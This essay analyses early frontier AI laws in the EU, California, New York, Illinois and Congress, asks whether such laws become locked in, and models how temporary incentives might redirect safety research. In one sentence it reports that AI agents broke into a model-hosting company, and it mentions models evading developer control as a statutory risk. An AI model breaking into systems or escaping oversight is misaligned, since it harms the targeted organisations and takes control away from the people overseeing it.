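# How Early Frontier AI Laws May Shape AI Research, and Why It Is Hard to Judge Which Are Right

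## What frontier AI laws require and whom they affect

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted the first of them in 2024, as part of its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The American laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without supervision, or escapes its developer's control. They mostly require a developer to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the government. At the start of December 2026, Congress had several frontier AI bills before it but had passed none.

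Legislators are writing frontier AI laws while the science of making AI systems safe is still young. One argument holds that these laws create incentives that outlast the conditions the laws were written for, and that these incentives affect which AI research people do, who does it and where. A longer-lasting incentive would do more good if it drew researchers into useful safety work, and more harm if it was badly aimed.

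This worry is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, argued that governments can easily change a new technology's course early on, but cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge favoured small steps that people can easily reverse, so that mistakes show up early and do little damage, over holding a technology back until someone proves it safe. The argument about frontier AI laws applies his reasoning to the laws themselves, because a legislature can shape a statute most easily when it knows least about what the statute will do.

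### Models, developers and researchers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A statute needs a more precise definition, because a company must be able to tell whether the law applies to it, preferably before it spends money on training. Legislators have therefore settled on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about four months to reach that total.

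The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and the European AI Office can designate models below it. As of May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and that around fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. CSIS infers that California's heavier rules reach only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, so a database of outside estimates will miss models. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expects a federal draft with a similar test to cover Anthropic, Google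 and Meta as well.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Several laws add a revenue threshold and put their heaviest duties only on developers above it.

The research community is much wider than the regulated companies. The companies' own research teams can work directly on unreleased models, while academics mostly study smaller models or rely on whatever access a company grants. Independent evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities or misbehaviour. Government institutes do similar work, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some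 of this work is safety research, which aims to understand, measure and reduce the harm AI systems could do, and some is capability research, which aims to make them able to do more.

California's law imposes no obligations on a university group that trains only small models. Developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations have the same obligations whether they release the weights or keep them secret. The American laws affect evaluators and academics mainly indirectly, through what the regulated companies publish, whom they hire as auditors and what access they allow.

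### From SB 1047 to the enacted laws

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, went further than any existing state law. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and to expensive fine-tuned versions of them. A developer would have had to be able to completely shut down a model and any derivatives under the developer's control, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. The bill would also have placed duties on outside auditors and protected whistleblowers, including contractors' employees.

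Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he objected to the bill's coverage test. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also commissioned the expert study that became the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

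Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty and the rules for computing providers. Newsom signed it a year after the veto, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that technology companies pressed for changes, and that the text Governor Kathy Hochul approved that December closely followed California's. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* dates her signature on the final version to March 2026. Illinois approved a law, SB 315, later in 2026.

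| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models of at least 10²³ FLOP; heavier duties from 10²⁵ FLOP or by designation | All: technical documentation, copyright policy. Heavier tier: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Apply from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | CSIS for coverage and duties; Article 113 of the Act for dates |
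| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: transparency report with each new model, incident reports. Heavier tier: published frontier AI framework, summaries of risk from internal use | Signed September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | AGORA; DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | Same test as California | Published risk framework, disclosures filed with the state, incident reports | Final version signed March 27, 2026; in force January 1, 2027 | Davis Polk; CSIS |
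| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers and the third parties that evaluate them | Safety framework and incident reports, plus compulsory third-party audits | Approved in 2026 | CSIS |

SB 53's main requirement is that large developers publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The statute is far less specific about what developers must do about such a risk, and lets them choose their own safeguards and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must then comply with their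 published framework, review it at least once a year, and justify any material change within 30 days.

So the law makes a company's own promises legally binding and also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

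SB 53 applies to any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, although CSIS treats the $500 million revenue line as a condition for the law to apply at all. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summary requirement matters for research because it covers systems that nobody outside the company has seen.

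New York's final law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, and CSIS notes that legislators removed an earlier version's whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version covered only models whose training computation had also cost more than $100 million, while the final text adopted California's definition. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

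The EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American laws do. The Act states the duties of the heavier tier in broad terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code also covers risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Providers with models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

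Legislators have disagreed most about outside scrutiny. California's legislature added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislature removed a similar requirement from RAISE. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessors. The European Code calls for external evaluators, but a company may go without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and its law is the only one of the three state laws to have one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

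Audit requirements accomplish little without competent auditors, and two California bills from 2025 addressed the auditors themselves. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state designate private organizations to certify AI systems, and that certification give a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. Virginia has been more cautious. According to DLA Piper, a recent law there directs officials to study the feasibility of independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to check a developer's safety practices. These organizations have since become central to the federal debate.

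### Congress and the White House

Federal lawmakers first tried to block state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding.

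On June 4, 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its terms. The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have preempted, or displaced, state laws on how companies build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use the models. Both the requirements and the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Two software trade associations supported the draft, but the AFL-CIO,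 the main federation of American labour unions, and several consumer groups objected to the preemption.

The sponsors then broke the draft up, because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records as introduced on July 23. It keeps California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but sorts developers into three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

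- Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, would also register with the government, publish a framework and undergo an annual audit of whether it complies with that framework.
- A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would in addition retain a licensed verification organization.

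The spending test would subject a heavily funded start-up with modest sales to the framework and audit duties, whereas California's revenue test leaves it in the lighter tier. The annual auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, while the verification organization judges whether the promise was good enough. For that judgment, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires precautions to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53's framework rules contain no such test. Applying it would require researchers to measure both benefit and risk, which they do not yet know how to do reliably.

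The bill is also stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting. California counts stolen weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition and shortens the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. This provision would affect research most directly, since an order could halt a training run. Officials could raise but not lower the bill's compute and money thresholds by regulation. States could not impose new duties of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, a restriction aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

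In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the break-in, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in late August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He hoped for a committee vote in September. That month, however, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a recombined package, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

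Other members of Congress want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's general threshold as 10²⁵ operations. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, which would stop much safety research as well as capability research. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, which would revive the shutdown duty from SB 1047.

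The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 set up a framework through which companies can choose to give the government access to models before release. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on September 29, under which each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. But the administration has also used binding powers. According to CSIS, an export control directive of June 12 blocked people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

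Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, which changed the prospects for a federal statute. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. It would then still need the signature of a president who has resisted mandatory rules, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override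 his veto.

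## Why early laws tend to last, and when they do not

The obstacles that have kept Congress from passing a frontier AI law would also protect such a law once it passed. Opponents would have to pass another statute to repeal it, and the president could veto that statute. A law can therefore stay in force long after the majority that passed it has lost power. Social scientists give further reasons to expect early laws to last, many of which come from an economist's work on how technologies compete.

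### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where many people acquire cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Nobody has a preference at first, but each side becomes more attractive as more people drive on it. A few chance decisions give one side a lead, other drivers join it, and the island ends up with a convention that may not be the better one.

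His model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of adopter, who arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose *m* people have already chosen A and *n* have chosen B. An adopter of the first type gains *a* + *rm* from choosing A and *b* + *rn* from choosing B. Since *a* is larger than *b*, this type naturally prefers A. The second type prefers B. If *r* is positive, adopters of the first type switch to B once its lead, *n* − *m*, exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. For example, if A's natural advantage is worth 10 units to them and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit, they switch once B is more than 10 adopters ahead. From then on both types choose B, and its lead can only grow. A would win in the same way if it got far enough ahead first.

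Until one technology reaches that point, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one. An observer who knows everyone's preferences, but not the order in which people will arrive, cannot predict the winner. Arthur calls the result lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds that governments cannot easily undo it with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

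Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied this argument to laws and institutions. He uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative gets harder. He takes four conditions that produce such processes from Arthur's work: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and a need to guess which option others will choose.

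Pierson argues that politics meets these conditions at least as often as markets do, and is worse at correcting mistakes. A company with a poor product loses customers to its rivals, but people who dislike a statute usually cannot switch to another. Voters and officials find it hard to tell which rule caused which result. A politician who replaces a bad rule often loses support before the next election, while a successor gets the benefit. Legislators also deliberately make some rules hard to change, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

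Sceptics define lock-in more strictly. A FindLaw account of the debate reserves the term for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and the burden of switching would be small. By that definition, a law's age is not evidence of lock-in. Pierson himself acknowledges that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system, though he regards that as an easy case because the burden of switching was small. The drivers on Arthur's island had no government to do this, but a legislature can change a compute threshold with one amendment. Arthur's model therefore better explains why legislatures copy each other than why any one legislature keeps its own law.

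### How a law can build support for itself

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a law changes the politics that later decide its fate. The simplest way is through companies' spending on compliance. Suppose rule A would cost a developer $20 million to prepare for and $5 million a year to follow, while an equally protective rule B would cost $15 million and $4 million. Over ten years, rule A would cost $70 million and rule B $55 million. But once the developer has prepared for rule A, following it for ten more years costs $50 million, while switching to rule B still costs $55 million, so the developer has a reason to defend the worse rule.

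Compliance spending gives companies a reason to resist replacing a rule, but not to resist repealing it. A company that would save $5 million a year from repeal will defend the rule only if it helps the company in some other way, for example by reassuring customers or burdening competitors. New York's experience fits this account. Technology companies pressed for changes to the RAISE Act, and the resulting text was much closer to California's law, which they already had to prepare for. However, the companies may simply have wanted a weaker law.

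New agencies and professions can also come to depend on a law. Illinois's audit requirement gives AI evaluators paying clients, and the FRONTIER Act would create an industry of licensed verification organizations with a financial interest in keeping the requirement. SB 53 creates a much smaller constituency, because its reports go to an existing emergency services office. The Commerce Department set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, following President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute outlived the order and is now called CAISI.

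However, more than half of the federal agencies that Lewis (2002) studied in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* eventually closed. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 to test the old belief that agencies become safer as they age. They found that the risk of closure does not simply fall with age. They argue that this is because politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn about it. A new AI regulator might therefore seem secure for a few years and then face its highest risk of closure.

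When drafters copy an earlier law's definitions because courts, companies and their lawyers already understand them, they help that law's concepts last. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, describes a similar effect in railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable to one railway as more connecting lines use it. Early debates can also shape which kinds of law seem possible. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 at which 21 people testified, most of them from the technology industry. She argues that the witnesses' accounts of AI made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. However, her evidence is limited to what people said, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law whose text could show whether the testimony influenced it.

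People plan around a rule they expect to last. Developers schedule training runs, evaluators hire staff, and researchers learn skills that may be hard to use elsewhere. These plans make repeal more disruptive, so the expectation that a rule will last helps it last. If companies instead expect Congress to displace a state statute next year, they will put off preparing to comply with the statute, and Congress will disrupt fewer plans when it acts.

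### The California Report's internet case

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, makes the best-known case for path dependence in AI law. It argues that policymakers' early choices about technology and governance can create "enduring path dependencies", with internet security as the main example.

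The internet's first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers warned early about computer security, and a 1976 article reported 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but made no structural reforms, and the commercial internet inherited the same weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to secure the internet's foundations had passed.

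This is good evidence that technical designs can last, but much weaker evidence about laws. A computer that abandons the shared protocols can no longer communicate with the rest of the network, which is almost exactly the situation in Arthur's model. A company that stops following a repealed statute loses nothing comparable. Engineers made most of these choices, and the case includes no early internet law that legislators later tried and failed to change. The lock-in was also incomplete, because engineers have since added encryption on top of the old protocols. Most web traffic now uses it, although this took decades.

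The estimates of the cost of the missed opportunity are also hard to reconcile. Bommasani and colleagues put economic damage and security breaches at millions of dollars a year, but consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions of dollars. They acknowledge that AI differs from the internet because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over their release.

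The law under which Morris was convicted has lasted. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 was only two years old when he released the program. Congress has amended it several times since, but it remains the main federal law against hacking.

The study's tobacco case is more relevant to legislation. From 1966, federal law required cigarette packs to carry a one-line health warning. Companies had lobbied against anything stronger, and the weak federal rule blocked states' attempts to go further. Congress strengthened the wording in 1969 and again in 1984, but still barred states from requiring their own health warnings on the packs. The text of the warning proved much easier to change than the division of power between the federal government and the states. If the same holds for AI, the preemption clause in a federal law could outlast the safety duties that Congress passed with it.

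### How one threshold passed from text to text

The clearest example of persistence in AI law so far is the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than that to train. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but by then the threshold had appeared in California's SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill partly because it focused on model size, yet SB 53 used the same threshold. New York then replaced its own definition with California's, and the FRONTIER Act also uses 10²⁶.

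The financial tests that accompany the number have changed far more. The executive order had none, SB 1047 used the cost of training, SB 53 uses a developer's revenue, and the FRONTIER Act combines revenue with development spending. The duties also changed, from reporting to the government, to being able to shut a model down, to publishing and following a framework.

Drafters probably copied the threshold partly for convenience, because a developer can count its operations once and use the total in several jurisdictions. But they may also have kept it because nobody had persuaded them that another measure was better. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise legislators to be ready to change the measure as well as the number. Under the sceptics' definition, the threshold was not locked in if no better measure was available, even if it no longer identifies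 the most capable models.

The European Union's experience suggests that history played some part. Its legislators separately chose a main threshold of 10²⁵, which has also lasted. So the technology did not dictate either figure, and the EU and the United States have each kept the one they started with. But three years is a short time, and drafters can depart from an earlier number, as the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act did in choosing 10²⁵.

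Frontier AI frameworks became a legal requirement in a similar way. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within a year. Each described levels of dangerous capability that would call for stronger safeguards, but the companies used different scales. For example, Anthropic had "ASL-3" safeguards, OpenAI had "Medium" and "High" risk levels, and Google had a "critical capability level" (Bommasani and colleagues). SB 53 required large developers to have such a document, without choosing between the scales. New York and Illinois followed, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally.

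The legal duty to publish a safety framework looks likely to last, perhaps for decades, because the largest companies were already writing frameworks and several laws now rely on them. The safety commitments in those frameworks are much less likely to last and could change every year, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken a safeguard as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

### How often governments change laws

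Research on other laws gives a rough idea of how long a frontier AI law might last, although the findings seem to conflict at first. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress often restructures or ends federal programmes. It covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited the study's estimate that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change or end within a decade.

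Berry and colleagues argue that a Congress is most likely to cut, transform or end programmes when its partisan make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. The number of programmes that ended rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration. This suggests that SB 53 is safer from repeal than a federal law would be, because Democrats have controlled California's legislature for decades, while control of Congress often changes.

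The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found much more persistence. *How long do policy changes matter* summarizes his research on more than 800 state policies that Americans have voted on in referendums since 1900. He included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the passing threshold. Policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed, so any later difference between the two groups should come from the vote. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed.

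Both sets of findings are consistent with governments revising laws often but seldom going back to having no law at all. Berry and colleagues count a restructured programme as changed, whereas Freitas-Groff counts a policy as still in place if some version of it operates, so a law that legislators amend every few years could look short-lived in the first study and long-lived in the second. Neither study covers rules much like SB 53, which spends little public money and imposes most of its costs on a handful of companies with the means to lobby against it.

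Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because people stop paying attention after the vote. This explanation also fits poorly with the theory of policy feedback, and he found no evidence that policies create their own support over time or that voters change their minds about them. Policies that drew more news coverage, or directly affected more people, were less durable. By that measure, frontier AI laws should be less durable than most, since AI companies, legislators and journalists are unlikely to forget about them.

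He also found that when a policy leaves room for negotiation, as it does with taxes and much of what Congress considers, a failed proposal often passes later in a weaker form. SB 1047's failure and the later passage of SB 53 fit this pattern closely.

### What has already changed in AI law

Governments have already revised several early AI rules, some within months. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Its legal form does not fully explain why it ended so soon. An executive order is in principle easier to undo than a statute, because a president can revoke it alone, but Freitas-Groff mentions research that found an even lower rate of repeal for executive orders than for the policies he studied. The order also dealt with a prominent subject, and the president who revoked it was from a different party than the one who issued it. Both factors make repeal more likely.

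Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, before anyone had to comply, and has since revised it. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. New York also revised the RAISE Act after its approval in December 2025, before companies had to start complying.

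In all three places, legislators made changes before the affected duties applied. This fits the argument about compliance costs, since companies that have not yet built their systems lose little when a rule changes. Companies also have the most to gain from lobbying at this stage, because they can still avoid the expense altogether. A frontier AI law is probably most vulnerable between being signed and taking effect. SB 53 is already in effect, but RAISE will not be until January 2027.

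China is a different kind of example, because its regulators soon added new rules but kept an important part of the old ones. They announced rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated media, on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. New measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) argues that ChatGPT had quickly made the first rules obsolete, including their terminology. The terminology did go out of date, but the first rules stayed in force, and the 2023 measures refer to them for the duty to label generated images and video.

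Congress could also override, or preempt, American state laws. *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. But preemption would not necessarily end the states' influence. The FRONTIER Act would govern much of what California's SB 53 covers while keeping its compute threshold and its requirement for a framework, so parts of SB 53 could survive in federal law even if California's own rules stopped applying.

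Definitions, types of document and reporting channels have lasted better than start dates, financial cut-offs and expensive duties. Legislators can reuse a definition without reopening the argument about what it should trigger, but an expensive duty gives a few companies a strong reason to fight it each time it is proposed. California and New York both dropped compulsory outside audits during drafting, and SB 1047's shutdown duty has not reappeared in any enacted state law. Developers can reasonably expect to be counting operations and publishing frameworks in ten years. Evaluators have much less reason to expect steady demand for compulsory audits, because only Illinois requires them so far and Congress could still replace its law.

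## How a temporary rule can permanently change what researchers work on

A law can affect research even after legislators repeal it. If it draws researchers into a field for several years, they produce methods, tools and trained students, and by then working in the field may be rewarding enough that they stay. Economists call the way incentives steer innovation "directed technical change". Their best-known argument that a temporary policy can have a permanent effect comes from work on climate change.

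*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind and coal power. Producing the dirty input damages the environment, and enough damage causes an irreversible disaster. In each period, every scientist chooses whether to work on machines for the clean input or the dirty one. Those who succeed in improving a machine get a one-period patent on it and earn the profits. Each improvement builds on earlier ones in the same field, and the dirty machines are much more advanced at the start.

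### What makes one field pay more

Scientists choose the field where they expect research to earn more. The ratio of expected profits in the two fields is:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. The other symbols are:

- Π, the profit a scientist can expect from research in a field
- η, the probability that the research succeeds
- p, the price of the input
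- L, the amount of labour that produces the input
- A, the average productivity of the field's machines at the end of the previous period
- α, the share of an input's revenue that its producers spend on machines

If the ratio is above 1, clean research pays more. The price term favours the less advanced field, whose output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. The labour term favours the field with more workers, because they use more machines. The productivity term favours the field that already has better machines to build on.

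Prices and labour themselves depend on productivity, so Acemoglu and colleagues also write the ratio without them:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × ((1 + γ·ηc·sc)/(1 + γ·ηd·sd))^(−φ−1) × (Ac/Ad)^(−φ), where φ = (1−α)(1−ε)

Here γ is the proportion by which a success improves a machine, and s is the share of all scientists who work in a field. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily producers swap one input for the other. If ε is 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of the dirty input reduces its use relative to the clean one by about 3 percent.

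When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and φ is negative. The productivity ratio then has a positive exponent, so the more advanced field pays more. Scientists join it, which widens its lead and raises its pay further, much as each new driver on Arthur's island made one side of the road more attractive. Dirty machines start ahead, so unless a government intervenes, all research goes to them and the economy ends in disaster.

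A large enough subsidy for clean research reverses the process. While the subsidy lasts, only clean machines improve. Once they are far enough ahead, clean research is more profitable even without help, so the government can end the subsidy and scientists will keep working on clean machines. A tax on profits from dirty machines would work equally well, so the model can apply to laws that burden one line of work as well as laws that fund another.

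But redirecting research does not always prevent the damage. If ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third, dirty production eventually stops growing. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, scientists stay in the clean field but dirty production keeps growing, partly because a more productive economy can supply dirty producers with more machines, so the government has to regulate permanently.

### An illustration for AI

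The following example applies Acemoglu and colleagues' model to AI, which they did not do, and uses a hypothetical starting gap and growth rate. Suppose developers can build systems for the same job using either safety-oriented methods or a rival approach. The safety-oriented methods produce systems that engineers can inspect and control, but they are only half as productive. Whichever approach researchers work on improves by 5 percent a period, while the other does not improve. Research on either approach is equally likely to succeed.

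In their numerical example, Acemoglu and colleagues set α to one third and used 3 as their lower value for ε, which makes −φ equal to 4/3. If we leave out the formula's small middle term, relative pay is the productivity ratio raised to the power 4/3. Safety-oriented research starts with a productivity ratio of 1/2, so it pays about 40 percent of what its rival pays, since (1/2)^(4/3) is about 0.40. A subsidy has to multiply that pay by just over 2.5 to attract researchers.

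The subsidy can shrink as the gap closes. After 15 periods, safety-oriented methods are 4 percent more productive than the rival, and research on them pays about 5 percent more without a subsidy. If the government starts five periods late, the rival will have improved, so the subsidy must begin near 3.5 and last 20 periods. Safety-oriented methods then overtake the rival in period 25 instead of period 15.

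| Periods from now | Productivity relative to rival, starting now | Pay multiplier needed, starting now | Productivity relative to rival, starting five periods late | Pay multiplier needed, starting five periods late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.50 | Not yet started |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 1.04 | None | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.33 | None | 0.81 | 1.3 |
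| 25 | 1.69 | None | 1.04 | None |

A subsidy that ends too soon has no lasting effect. If it ends after ten periods, safety-oriented research still pays only about three quarters as much as the rival, so researchers return to the rival, and ten periods later the gap is as wide as it was at the start. The House discussion draft, which would have expired after three years, could have changed research permanently in this way only if safety-oriented methods had caught up by then.

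The size of the incentive matters just as much. Multiplying the pay of one field by 2.5 has the same effect as taking away 60 percent of the other field's profits. Current transparency laws almost certainly cost developers far less than that. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million revenue threshold. On these numbers, such laws would redirect research only if the two approaches were already close, or if something else also favored the same shift.

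The answer also depends heavily on ε. If ε were 10, the exponent would be 6, and the subsidy would have to multiply pay by 64 at first to overcome the same gap. Delay would also do more harm, because customers who can easily switch make little use of the weaker technology while it catches up. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate in their climate example that, with ε at 10 and a very low discount rate, a ten-year delay would be as harmful as losing 8.5 percent of consumption in every period.

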